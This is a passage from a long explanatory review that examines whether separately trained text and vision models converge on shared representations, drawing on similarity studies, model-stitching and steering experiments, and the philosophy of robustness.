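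The fall in the score also depends on keeping k, the number of nearest neighbours counted, fixed. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the set, while ten out of 15 million are the closest 0.00007%. When the researchers counted the closest 1% at every size, the score stayed about the same. So the original measurement detected real agreement about broad groups of things rather than fine distinctions within them.

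They tested several other explanations for the fall, but it remained when they chose the best layers separately for each set size, used larger models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words. It also appeared when they compared text with video and with sound.

Another of their tests shows a weakness in the score. They started with one caption per picture and added up to ten more for each. A caption's closest neighbours were then often other captions of the same picture, while the picture's closest neighbours were different pictures. The score fell from 0.110 to 0.008, although CKA hardly changed. The researchers accept that the score fell because of how it works, not because the models had become less alike.

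### How close the models come to the ceiling

Measures that do not change with the size of the set give less extreme results. *Back into Plato's Cave* also reports results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with a detailed caption for each photograph. It used measures including CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items from most to least alike in each model and correlates the two rankings. Two vision models from different generations, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had an RSA of about 0.82, and models from the same generation reached about 0.95.

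Text-vision pairs reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA. The scores differ because CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the embeddings vary most, while RSA counts every ranking equally. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three most important directions in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. Each of the other directions contained structure that models with the same kind of input agreed on, so they were not just noise.

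On ImageNet, text and vision models agree about pictures within a class about as well as they agree about how the classes relate to one another, when each score is compared with its ceiling. Agreement about the classes was 0.79, or about 84% of the 0.94 ceiling set by the least similar pair of vision models. Agreement within a class was 77–85% of its own ceiling. The evidence that the models diverge on fine detail is therefore stronger for nearest neighbours in large sets than for similarities within ImageNet classes.

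Longer captions raised the scores between text-only and vision models and closed part of the gap, but the scores stopped rising at 100–250 words. Pairs of models with the same kind of input had high scores at every caption length. If missing information were the only problem, the scores between text-only and vision models should have kept rising with longer captions. The researchers conclude that vision and language models organise the same information differently. But even a long caption may leave out things that a picture shows, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

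### Correcting for a noisy caption

Two people who caption the same photograph will choose different words and mention different things. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* uses this variation to separate a model's response to the scene from its response to one person's wording. If the deviations due to individual captions are unrelated to one another and to the picture, then

measured CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability.

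The corrected figure is the CKA that would result from averaging over infinitely many captions of each picture. Text reliability is 1 if a model encodes every caption of a picture the same way, and falls as the encoding depends more on the wording. Image reliability is 1 in the picture test because each photograph has only one version.

The correction changes which models seem best aligned. The table compares two language models with DINOv2 on 3,200 photographs.

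| Language model | Measured CKA | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (22 million parameters) | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |

MiniLM is a small model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. Its lead over Pythia disappears after the correction, so the lead came from MiniLM's lower sensitivity to wording rather than from a closer match with the vision model. On 5,000 video clips, MiniLM again scored higher before the correction and Pythia scored higher after it.

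In one test, the method used two captions per clip to predict the CKA that would result from averaging 6, 12 or 18 others. The predictions were off by 0.004 or less on average. A similar test on photographs did not meet the standard set in advance, apparently because the estimates were less precise. Averaging captions also raises the neighbour score. For Pythia, the score rose from 0.118 with one caption per photograph to 0.211 with the average of five.

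Noise also affects the ceiling. Researchers usually give two language models the same captions, so the models share each caption's quirks as well as its subject. The median CKA between language models was 0.574 with the same caption and only 0.193 with different captions of the same picture. Two vision models that process the same photograph likewise share its lighting, viewpoint and other incidental details. Some of the agreement between models of the same type may therefore come from the shared caption or photograph itself rather than from what it depicts, and a text-vision pair cannot agree for that reason.

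With the correction, the gap between Pythia's score and the same-modality ceiling depends on the data. On photographs, Pythia scored 0.672 with DINOv2, almost as high as the 0.679 between DINOv2 and its closest match among vision models from other families. On video clips, where the study used different captions and frames for models of the same kind, Pythia scored 0.546 and the best pair of vision models from different families scored 0.684. Other vision models agreed with DINOv2 far less than Pythia did, at about 0.12 on photographs, so there is no single same-modality ceiling.

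The study's author describes the corrected score as alignment with the caption expected from a particular group of writers following particular instructions. The author accepts that even this score is not a comparison with the scene itself, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that every caption shares.

### Whether better language models still align better

The upward trend in similarity scores that Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 mattered more to their hypothesis than the low scores did, because models can be converging while their scores are still low. Whether the trend continues is disputed.

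*Back into Plato's Cave* reports a test of 55 language models on the original 1,024 Wikipedia items. The researchers fitted a straight line relating ability to similarity score in the 19 original models and checked how well it predicted the scores of 36 newer ones. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the newer models' average score, and negative for worse ones. R² was 0.49 when they measured ability by how well models predict text and 0.30 when they measured it by how well models complete everyday descriptions, so the trend partly continued. When they measured ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −0.58 and −1.75. The strongest new models' similarity scores levelled off or fell.

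Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the Wikipedia captions were partly responsible, since many are short and describe little of what is in the picture. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several sets of captions and correlated the similarity scores with the language models' results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

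| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| DOCCI (long, detailed, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 |

The correlation for CC3M was not statistically significant. Herbst and colleagues suggest that captions need to be accurate and visually informative. Caption length does not seem to matter, because the trend held when a language model shortened the DOCCI captions. On DOCCI, they found an even stronger correlation, 0.73, with a science test, but no significant correlation with a mathematics test.

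The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is about whether better models score higher and the other is about whether scores still fit the old line. Suppose the old line predicts scores of 0.16, 0.175 and 0.19 for three new models, and the real scores are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17. Better models still score higher, and the correlation is perfect, yet R² is about −2.6 because the scores rise more slowly than the line. Scores can therefore keep rising as models improve, but by less than before. Herbst and colleagues also included older, weaker models among their 21, so their correlation does not show that the very best models are still gaining.

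Caption noise could also produce or hide a trend with model size. In the Pythia family, measured CKA on photographs fell from 0.438 for the smallest model to 0.407 for the largest, while corrected CKA rose from 0.655 to 0.672. The larger models were more sensitive to wording. In the BLOOM family, measured CKA rose with size, and about two-thirds of the rise came from greater reliability.

Both sides of the dispute use comparison sets of about 1,000 items, so the dispute concerns only agreement about the closest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports no trend with ten neighbours and a million Wikipedia items. Nobody seems to have checked whether the trend on DOCCI holds in a set of that size.

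With good captions, the scores are well above those reported in 2024. Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.3 for some text-vision pairs, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality. Some of these pairs scored higher than CLIP's own image and text encoders, which reached 0.317 on one set of captions and 0.292 on DOCCI. CLIP is trained to place each picture close to its own caption, so its encoders are strongly linked even though their neighbour scores are modest. A low score therefore doesn't mean two models would be hard to connect.

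### Similarity between untrained networks

The shuffling correction removes similarity that would arise regardless of the pairing. It does not remove similarity that comes from the design of the networks rather than from anything they learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked for this by comparing untrained language models, whose internal settings were still random. They gave 14 models 800 questions and compared every pair.

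| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Training made the models less alike. Wide embeddings probably inflated the CKA scores, since language models often have thousands of entries per embedding and there were only 800 questions. Embedding width would not explain the neighbour scores, which show the same pattern.

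Usama and Chang take this as evidence against the idea that training makes models more similar. But they compared language models only with one another, and they gave all the models the same questions. Even a random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so similar wording among the questions can produce agreement between two random networks. An untrained language model and an untrained vision model have no similar basis for agreement, because captions and pixel grids have no obvious surface features in common. The control therefore casts more doubt on ceilings based on pairs of language models than on text-vision scores.

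In the same study, the trained models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). This was true in three of the four subjects, but in mathematics the models were more alike on the easier questions. The overall pattern is at odds with Huh and colleagues' comparison of converging models to scientists whose theories converge on the truth.

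### What the scores can show about content

A text-vision score that survives the shuffling correction shows that the two layouts are related. But states about tokens and states about pixels could also have related layouts, because captions and pictures share some of their statistics. A score would be evidence that the states are about the world only if it were higher than states about inputs could produce, and none of these studies estimates how high a score such states could produce.

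The scores are better evidence about what information the embeddings carry. If a picture's neighbours in the vision model help to predict its caption's neighbours in the language model, then the vision model's embedding carries information about what the caption describes. For most captions, this is information about what was in front of the camera, or at least what broad kind of thing it was. The scores do not show whether the model uses this information.

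Broad agreement does little to solve the disjunction problem. Among 1,024 varied pictures, the ten closest to a picture of a dog will probably include other animals. A vision state that means "dog" and a language state that means "dog or fox" could therefore produce identical lists of neighbours. Researchers would need a set with many dogs and many foxes to tell the two states apart, but the neighbour lists stop matching in large sets.

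Even in such a set, the score would not distinguish a correct state from a mistaken one. Suppose a caption calls a fox a dog. If both models wrongly place the item among the dogs, the score goes up. If the vision model correctly places the picture among the foxes while the language model places the caption among the dogs, the score goes down.

A low score is also weak evidence against distal content. The vision model that groups cars by camera angle may be responding more to a feature of the photograph than to one of the car, which would support a proximal reading of that part of its layout. But if one person sorted photographs of cars by angle and another sorted them by make, their neighbour lists would hardly overlap either, even though both people were thinking about cars.

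## Tests that translate between models or change their internal states

A similarity score compares how two models arrange their embeddings, but a high score doesn't show that either model could use the structure they share. Researchers can test this by passing one model's embeddings to another, or by changing a state inside a model and checking whether its answers change as expected.

### Joining a vision model to a language model

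In model stitching, researchers join two trained networks with a small connecting layer. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* to connect vision models to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Their connecting layer was a linear map, so each number it produced was a weighted sum of the numbers in a picture's embedding. GPT-J received these numbers in place of its usual token embeddings and wrote a caption. They trained the map on captioned pictures and left both models unchanged.

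The researchers then tested the joined models on photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted how often the caption named the right one.

| Vision model | What it learned from | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59% |
| NFRN50 | Pictures with category labels | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 13% |
| NFRN50, untrained | Nothing | 0.4% |

When the captions based on BEIT named the wrong animal, they usually named a similar one. But BEIT's embeddings did little to help GPT-J answer questions about pictures. Given four examples, GPT-J answered 32% of the questions correctly with BEIT's embeddings and 37% with no picture.

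Further training to sort pictures into labeled categories raised BEIT's score on one captioning test from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. People chose those categories, so some of the structure that the better vision models share with GPT-J may come from how people classify things.

A linear map is also a weaker test than it sounds, because it can succeed even when the two models arrange the animals quite differently. If a vision model's embeddings for 50 animals point in 50 independent directions, a linear map can send each animal to any target. BEIT's embeddings have 1,024 entries, more than enough for 50 independent directions. The near misses don't rule this out, since a squirrel could come out as a rabbit only because the vision model places them close together. The training captions covered far more than 50 animals, which restricts the map, but a stricter test would restrict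 it directly.

Saha, He and Khosla (2026) did this in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* by allowing only rotations and reflections, which leave every distance unchanged and so can't repair a mismatch between two layouts. They took two OpenLLaMA language models and two DINOv2 vision models, and padded the shorter embeddings with zeros to match the length of the longest. They averaged the four models' embeddings, rotated or reflected each model's embeddings to fit the average as closely as possible, then recalculated the average and repeated these steps until it settled. They did this with 800 captioned photographs and tested the result on 200 others.

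| Task, with 200 options | Separately trained models after rotation | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the picture for a caption | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| Find the caption for a picture | 41.5% | 58.0% |

Random guessing would score 0.5%. The lead over CLIP in the first row is only three captions, but even coming close to CLIP is impressive, because CLIP was trained on a very large number of matched pictures and captions. The rotated models' similarity scores also tracked people's ratings of how well captions fitted pictures almost as well as CLIP's did (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.57).

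The comparison favours the rotated models in one way, because the 800 photographs came from the same collection as the test. The test also had only 200 options. Text and vision models agree much less about nearest neighbours when there are millions of items to choose from, so this kind of search would probably get much harder too.

### Matching without pairs

Both of these methods rely on people to say which caption belongs to which picture. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to find the pairs from the layouts alone. For each class of thing, such as dogs or trucks, they averaged the embeddings of many photographs in a vision model and of several phrases in a language model. They then looked for the matching π that minimises

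Σ (X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)))²

Here X(i, j) is the distance between classes i and j in the vision model, and Y gives the distance between the words that π assigns to them.

Suppose that in the vision model the dog is 0.4 from the fox and 0.9 from the truck, and the fox is 1.0 from the truck. In the language model, the same distances between the words are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1. The sum of the squared differences is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02 for the correct matching, 0.06 if "dog" and "fox" are swapped, and at least 0.42 for the other four matchings. Molyneux's cube and sphere have only one distance between them, so both matchings give the same sum, but three unequal distances can be enough to identify the correct matching.

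Ten classes can be matched in about 3.6 million ways. The best results came from DINOv2, which reached 80% accuracy on one collection of photographs and 100% on another, each with a different language model. Both collections contain six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Random matching would get 10% right on average, and a method that could only tell animals from vehicles would get 20%, so the two layouts must agree on more than that division. However, these were the best results from many model pairs, and they could be unstable. For one pair on the first collection, accuracy averaged 69.5% with a standard deviation of 24 points.

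For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairs to select classes on which the models already agreed well. Matching was often accurate with fewer than 40 of these classes and got worse with more. This shows that well-matched groups of classes exist, but selecting them this way requires already knowing the correct pairs. Computing time is another obstacle. It grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so doubling the number takes about 32 times as long. Faster methods that found only a nearly optimal matching often did little better than chance.

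As a demonstration, Schnaus and colleagues sorted photographs into ten clusters and matched the clusters to ten words, without using any labelled photographs. In the best case, this gave 51% of the photographs the right label.

Another of their experiments bears on the distality problem. They started with correctly paired photographs and captions, shuffled more and more of the pairs, and measured how far the agreement between the two layouts fell. It fell steadily for trained vision models. It also fell for an untrained vision network and for raw pixel values, although these started from much weaker agreement. The researchers suggest that pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green landscapes behind many animals. So a little of the agreement with language is already present in the raw pixels. Raw pixel values are a very crude summary of a picture, so more complicated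 features of the pixels could account for more of the agreement.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated individual embeddings without paired examples, but only between models that can read text. Their system, vec2vec, learns from two sets of embeddings, each made by a different model from a million passages, with no passage in both sets. It is trained to produce translations that another network can't distinguish from the target model's real embeddings. It is also trained to recover the original embedding when it translates one there and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings.

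To test a translation, the researchers checked whether the real embedding closest to it, out of 8,192 in the target model, came from the same passage. Among five text models, it did 82–100% of the time. For one pair of models, the rate fell from 91% to about zero when the researchers removed any one of several parts of the training procedure. With medical records, which were very different from the training passages, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%, reaching 100% only between two models built on the same base network. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations.

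For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered some information about the original text from the translated embeddings of up to 80% of emails. This is good evidence that the shared layout carries information about what a passage says. But all the models in these tests received words, so their states could match because they were all about words. CLIP also received only text when the researchers translated embeddings of passages into and out of it. The success rate fell to at most 35% for translations into CLIP and 72% for translations out of it, and for some models it was close to zero.

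### Changing a picture's state with a word

Translation shows what can be done with an embedding, but not how the original model uses it. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined this by changing states inside single models that handle several kinds of data, such as different languages, pictures and sounds. It proposes that these models form similar states in their middle layers for inputs with the same meaning. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has a "hub" where information from the different senses meets.

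The clearest experiment used Chameleon, a model trained on both text and pictures. The researchers showed it a two-coloured image, for example red and blue, and asked what the colours were. They replaced the states in the part of the network processing the red patches with the vector for the word "green" minus the vector for "red". They counted a success only if Chameleon answered green and blue. The blue half was a control, because if the change had simply made the word "green" more likely, Chameleon might have described both halves as green. When they made the change at the best layer, Chameleon gave the expected answer in more than 80% of 48 cases. The questions had to be simple, because even without interference Chameleon couldn't reliably say which flag had the two colours or how they were arranged.

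A similar experiment required an extra step of reasoning. Wu and colleagues played animal sounds to SALMONN, a model that processes audio and text, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. They shifted the model's states away from the word for the real animal and towards the word for another, for instance from "dog" towards "duck". As they made the shift larger, the model's answers moved in the expected direction. The new word was not the answer to the question, so the model must have used the altered state to work it out.

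The researchers altered a language model's state as it completed "4 = 1 +", so that it wrote 2 instead of 3. In up to about 90% of such cases, the model then added "+ 1", which made the sum correct.

The shared states therefore affect what these models do. The colour experiment also comes closer to Dretske's proposal than any comparison of separate models, because a picture and a word can lead to states that play the same role in one system. It is less clear that the states are about colours. The researchers changed them using vectors for words, and found that states in the middle layers of models trained mainly on English tend to resemble English words even when the input is something else. A model might answer questions about pictures by turning the pictures into something like English, so the altered state could be about the word "green" rather than the colour.

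A shared state can also have effects in a network that was first trained only on text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that when a text-only language model was connected to a vision model, some units in the language model responded to particular content in pictures. Changing these units' activity could remove a concept from the caption.

### Asking a text-only model to see or hear

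Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tried to change a language model's states through its instructions. They gave captions to Qwen3, a family of text-only models, and asked the models to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They averaged each model's internal states over the 128 tokens it wrote in response, then compared the layout of these averages with the layouts of states in DINOv2 and in BEATs, a model trained only on sounds.

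In the largest Qwen3 model they tested, the instruction to see raised the neighbour score with DINOv2 and lowered it with BEATs. The instruction to hear had the opposite effect. But when the researchers used the states from reading the prompt, before the model wrote anything, the instructions lowered the scores. The improvement therefore depended on what the model then wrote.

One caption was about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without an instruction to see, the model wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, it wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours were other dishes.

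Wang and colleagues checked whether any visual language would have the same effect. Adding ten random visual words to the captions lowered the scores, so the details had to suit the scene. Removing sensory words from the model's text also lowered them. When they had a "see" text rewritten in terms of sound, its layout became less like DINOv2's and more like that of BEATs.

They describe the model as behaving as if it had perceptual evidence. A simpler explanation is that the instruction makes the model write down what it has learned from text about how things look, which has much the same effect as giving it a longer caption. This also fits the failures. Given the caption "MOLA map of Suess", which refers to a map of part of Mars, the model told to see wrote about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and its neighbours matched DINOv2's less well than before.

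The experiment does show that the model has information about appearances and can use it. In another test, Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions about pictures using only their captions. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

### A thing, its picture and its name

Photographs often contain writing, so CLIP's image encoder can receive both a picture of a thing and its written name as pixels. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) investigated units in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. It compares this unit with cells in the human brain that respond to photographs and sketches of Halle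 Berry and to her written name.

These units can lead to strange errors. One unit responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering this unit. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

The iPod answer is an example of the disjunction problem in a real network. Suppose, for simplicity, that one unit produces the answer. If the unit is about iPods, its response to the apple is a mistake. If it is about the word "iPod", its response to the apple is correct, and its response to an iPod with no writing on it is a mistake. If it is about anything connected with iPods, both responses are correct.

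CLIP's training seems to support the last of these readings. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and captions for a photograph of an iPod and a photograph of a sign reading "iPod" are both likely to contain that word. Training therefore pushes CLIP to treat the two photographs at least partly alike. If the unit is about what a caption is likely to mention, it was not wrong about the apple, and we call the answer an error because we asked what the object was.

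The case also differs from Dretske's example of the kangaroo rat. When the rat sees and hears a snake, the same snake produces both signals. The scene with the apple contains no iPod, and the note is there because someone wrote it. The photograph and the written name lead to the same state because people use the name for the thing, so different inputs can produce one state without sharing a cause.

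A single unit may not show everything that CLIP distinguishes. OpenAI found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there, so the information must be spread across many units. CLIP might likewise represent the difference between an iPod and a label elsewhere in the network. We could test this by offering it the captions "an iPod" and "an apple with a note that reads iPod". If it reliably chose the second, it would be distinguishing the thing from its name, even if one of its units responded to both. Similarly, people with a "Halle Berry" cell don't mistake her written name for the actress.

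## How far text is independent of what people see

CLIP may treat an iPod and a handwritten "iPod" note alike because it learned from captions in which people use that word for the object. A text-only model and a vision model trained separately have no captions in common, but people wrote most of the text and took most of the photographs. Agreement between the two models may therefore come from the world itself or from how people describe and photograph it.

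### The argument from coincidence

Hacking, a philosopher of science, examines similar reasoning in the laboratory in *Microscopes*, a 1983 chapter. Blood platelets show small dots under an electron microscope, which could be parts of the cell or products of the microscope. To find out, researchers mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that they could return to the same spot with a fluorescence microscope, which relies on a quite different physical process. The dots showed up in the same places. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern. One researcher had expected to show that the dots were artefacts, but gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the pictures.

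Hacking accepts that such agreement isn't conclusive. It also shows only that the cell has some structure where the dots appear, and finding out what they are takes biochemistry.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. We trust that a table is real because its edges are in roughly the same place whether we look at them or touch them, and few illusions could fool several senses in the same way. Several methods, like Squint's two light detectors, are unlikely to go wrong together if their errors are independent. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, notes that Bayesian accounts of this reasoning typically rely on probabilistic independence.

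The methods may detect the same thing, and they do when they succeed, but they must not share a source of error. Wimsatt gives the example of twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection between groups rather than between individuals). Almost all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection overpowered selection between individuals. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all five.

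Both supporters and critics of group selection made the models, so the makers had not simply built in the answer they wanted. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of groups as just collections of individuals. This is a worrying precedent for text and pictures, because people's habits of thought could affect both.

### People in both channels

A dog typically reaches the two models like this:

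- dog → someone who notices it → words → language model
- dog → someone who notices it → camera → photograph → vision model

People write about and photograph what interests them, and they sort things into categories that need not match any division in nature. For example, gardeners write about pulling up dandelions, thistles and bindweed, and they photograph them in buckets and next to trowels. A text model and a vision model might therefore both place these plants close together. But botanists don't recognise weeds as a natural group, since a weed is roughly any plant that someone doesn't want. The models' agreement would come largely from what gardeners want.

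Text and vision models may therefore agree because both have picked up human categories. These categories are a common cause outside both models, so states about them would be about more than tokens or pixels. But a state might then be about what people count as a weed, rather than about any likeness the plants have apart from people.

Photographs also depend on how people see. As Ramidi and Scharp point out, ordinary photographs record only light that human eyes can detect. Lenses focus in ways that suit our vision, and common image formats discard details that people rarely notice. Most pictures also show the world from human eye level.

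Sometimes a caption writer has seen only the photograph, so the caption copies its errors. If the photograph shows a realistic china dog on a lawn, the caption will probably describe a real dog, whereas a writer who had been there would have known it was china. Pictures can also copy text, as when an editor finishes an article and then looks for a picture to fit it. Copied errors matter most in the captioned pictures that researchers use for testing, because they directly raise similarity scores.

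Shared training methods are another possible source of error. Some training methods spread embeddings evenly over a sphere regardless of the data, and Ramidi and Scharp suggest that this could make separately trained models easier to map onto one another.

A photograph usually records more than the photographer noticed. Someone who photographs a dog also captures the fence, the shadows and the weather, and a vision model can learn from all of them. Human labels also don't seem necessary for vision models to match language. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Luo and colleagues in which vision models trained without labels matched word embeddings better than models trained on labelled pictures did. People still chose what to photograph, but the label-free training didn't use human judgments about which pictures belonged together.

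### How much a second model adds

Suppose a language model groups certain plants together. The group is natural if the plants are alike whatever people think of them. Assume the model would show the group 80% of the time if it were natural and 10% of the time if it were not. If the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the group is natural are now 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1.

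A vision model with the same error rates then shows the same group. If the models' errors are independent, the odds rise to 0.8²/0.1², or 64 to 1.

Now suppose that most of the errors come from people. When a group isn't natural, there is a 10% chance that people have invented it anyway, as they did with weeds, and each model then picks it up 80% of the time. If people haven't invented it, each model still produces the group by accident about 2.2% of the time. Each model's error rate is the same as before:

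0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022 ≈ 0.1

But the chance that both models show a group that isn't natural has risen from 0.01 to

0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022² ≈ 0.064.

Assuming that people recognise every natural group, the odds are now only about 9.9 to 1.

| Models that show the group | Odds that it is natural, with independent errors | Odds that it is natural, with errors mostly from people |
|---|---|---|
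| 1 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 512 to 1 | just under 10 to 1 |

In the last column, the second model adds little and the third adds almost nothing. Adding more models could never raise the odds above 10 to 1, because there is always a 10% chance that people would have invented a group that isn't natural.

The agreement is still good evidence against separate accidents in the two models, which would coincide only about 0.04% of the time. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether people invented the groups. If people invented only 1% of the groups that aren't natural, and each model's error rate stayed at 10%, agreement between two models would give odds of about 43 to 1 in favor of a group being natural. So the value of agreement depends heavily on how often human categories depart from the world, which comparing more models trained on human data won't reveal.

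These odds concern only where a grouping comes from, and not whether the models' states are about plants or about tokens and pixels.

### What text reveals about colours and other sensations

Colour is a useful test because a text-only model has never received any. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared colour words in language models with human colour perception. According to Huh and colleagues, the distances between colours in the models were very similar to those in human perception, and more so in larger models. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the embeddings to a colour chart. Huh and colleagues avoided this in their own study because such a map distorts distances and can easily overfit 20 colours.

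They compared three layouts instead:

1. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and measured the distances between the sentences' embeddings. They did this with two language models.
2. For pictures, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours from small photographs and calculated how much more often two colours appeared within four pixels of each other than chance would predict. This used the same PMI measure as their proof, and no neural network.
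3. For human perception, they used CIELAB, a colour chart designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people.

After rotating, shifting, rescaling and if necessary mirroring the layouts to fit the chart, they found that all three were roughly the same.

The pixel counts don't depend on colour words, so shared naming can't explain the match, though human colour vision might explain part of it. A sodium street lamp gives off yellow light, while a screen can produce a similar yellow by mixing red and green. People call both "yellow", and an ordinary camera, with its red, green and blue sensors, may record both in much the same way. An animal with different receptors might easily tell them apart. Text and photographs can therefore both group two different kinds of light together, because both follow human vision.

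Wimsatt connects robustness with an old distinction between primary qualities, such as shape and size, which more than one sense can detect, and secondary qualities, such as colour and taste, which only one can. Seventeenth-century philosophers thought that only primary qualities were really in objects. On this view, colour is a poor test of whether two channels have found something in the world. People's writing about shape can draw on touch as well as sight, but their writing about colour comes from sight, so comparing it with photographs is a bit like consulting the same sense twice.

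Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities*, extended the comparison to pitch, loudness, timbre, consonants, colour and taste. They asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of items were, and the answers correlated with people's judgements in all six. GPT-4, which had also been trained on images, showed no particular advantage in the visual task. It did reproduce differences in how English and Russian speakers name colours, which suggests that it had learned the speakers' categories as well as something about colour.

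Later work covers a much wider range of things. Ramidi and Scharp describe a 2025 study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out, drawing on 1,854 objects in total. The judgements came from people, ChatGPT-3.5, and a Gemini model that also handles pictures. The researchers summarised the judgements from each source with 66 dimensions, such as whether an object has to do with animals or has a fine pattern. The models' dimensions closely matched people's and also matched activity in brain areas that respond selectively to certain categories.

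All these studies show that text carries a lot of information about how things look, sound and taste to people. But they test models against human judgements, so a model that had learned only how people think about objects would score as well as one that had learned about the objects themselves.

Huh and colleagues mention a study that uses a different kind of measure. Sharma and colleagues (2024) had language models write code that draws pictures, then trained a decent vision model on those drawings alone.

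### Levine's argument

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), the robotics researcher Sergey Levine asks why language models have acquired abilities that resemble those of the human mind. One explanation is that the simple method used to train them resembles the way the brain learns about the world. The method's success might seem to support this explanation, because scientists often trust theories that are both simple and powerful.

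Levine argues instead that language models learn by copying what the human mind does. People worked out how to think about the world, and their writing contains traces of that thinking. Training on those traces is a very indirect way of scanning human brains, and it produces "a crude copy of human cognitive processes". Levine thinks this is why models that learn from video had not matched the success of language models, since video models have to work out how the world behaves from recordings and language models can skip that step.

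*The Cave Allegory Revisited*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares GPT to a blind oracle in a deeper cave than Plato's. Plato's prisoners at least see the shadows, while the oracle only hears the prisoners talking.

The poorer results from video could have other causes, such as the amount of detail in a video. But if Levine is right, a language model would stand in for the people who wrote its text, and comparing it with a vision model would test whether human ways of organising things also emerge from pixels. If they do, that is some evidence that those ways of organising things fit the world, although its main weakness would be that people also chose and framed the pictures. Levine's argument therefore weakens the idea that text is a second view of the world, separate from human thought, more than it weakens the idea that text contains information about the world.

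### Descriptions that the world causes

Ramidi and Scharp argue that text is still linked to the world even though it comes through people. If Søgaard is right that words occur together because things do, patterns in things indirectly cause the patterns in text.

Indirect links are normal in science. Wimsatt, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, notes that a measurement often depends on a long causal chain. A galvanometer, which measures electric current, has a light needle on jewelled bearings so that inertia and friction barely affect it. The reading is still about the current, not the bearings. Likewise, if seeing, describing and learning from the description each preserved a fact 95% of the time, the fact would survive all three steps about 86% of the time (0.95³).

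The comparison with a galvanometer also shows a flaw in text as an instrument. Engineers designed the galvanometer to limit irrelevant influences, but the world's writing was not designed to cancel out human interests, so it reflects those interests as well as the world.

Two of the studies that Ramidi and Scharp survey support the link with data that depend less on human perception. Kumar and colleagues compared people's descriptions of smells, such as "citrus" and "woody", with the chemical features of the molecules responsible, and found that chemically similar molecules tended to have similar descriptions. A program trained on the chemical features could predict the kind of description with an accuracy score of 0.7–0.8, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Smell words therefore carry information about molecules, even though most people who use the words know nothing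 about those molecules.

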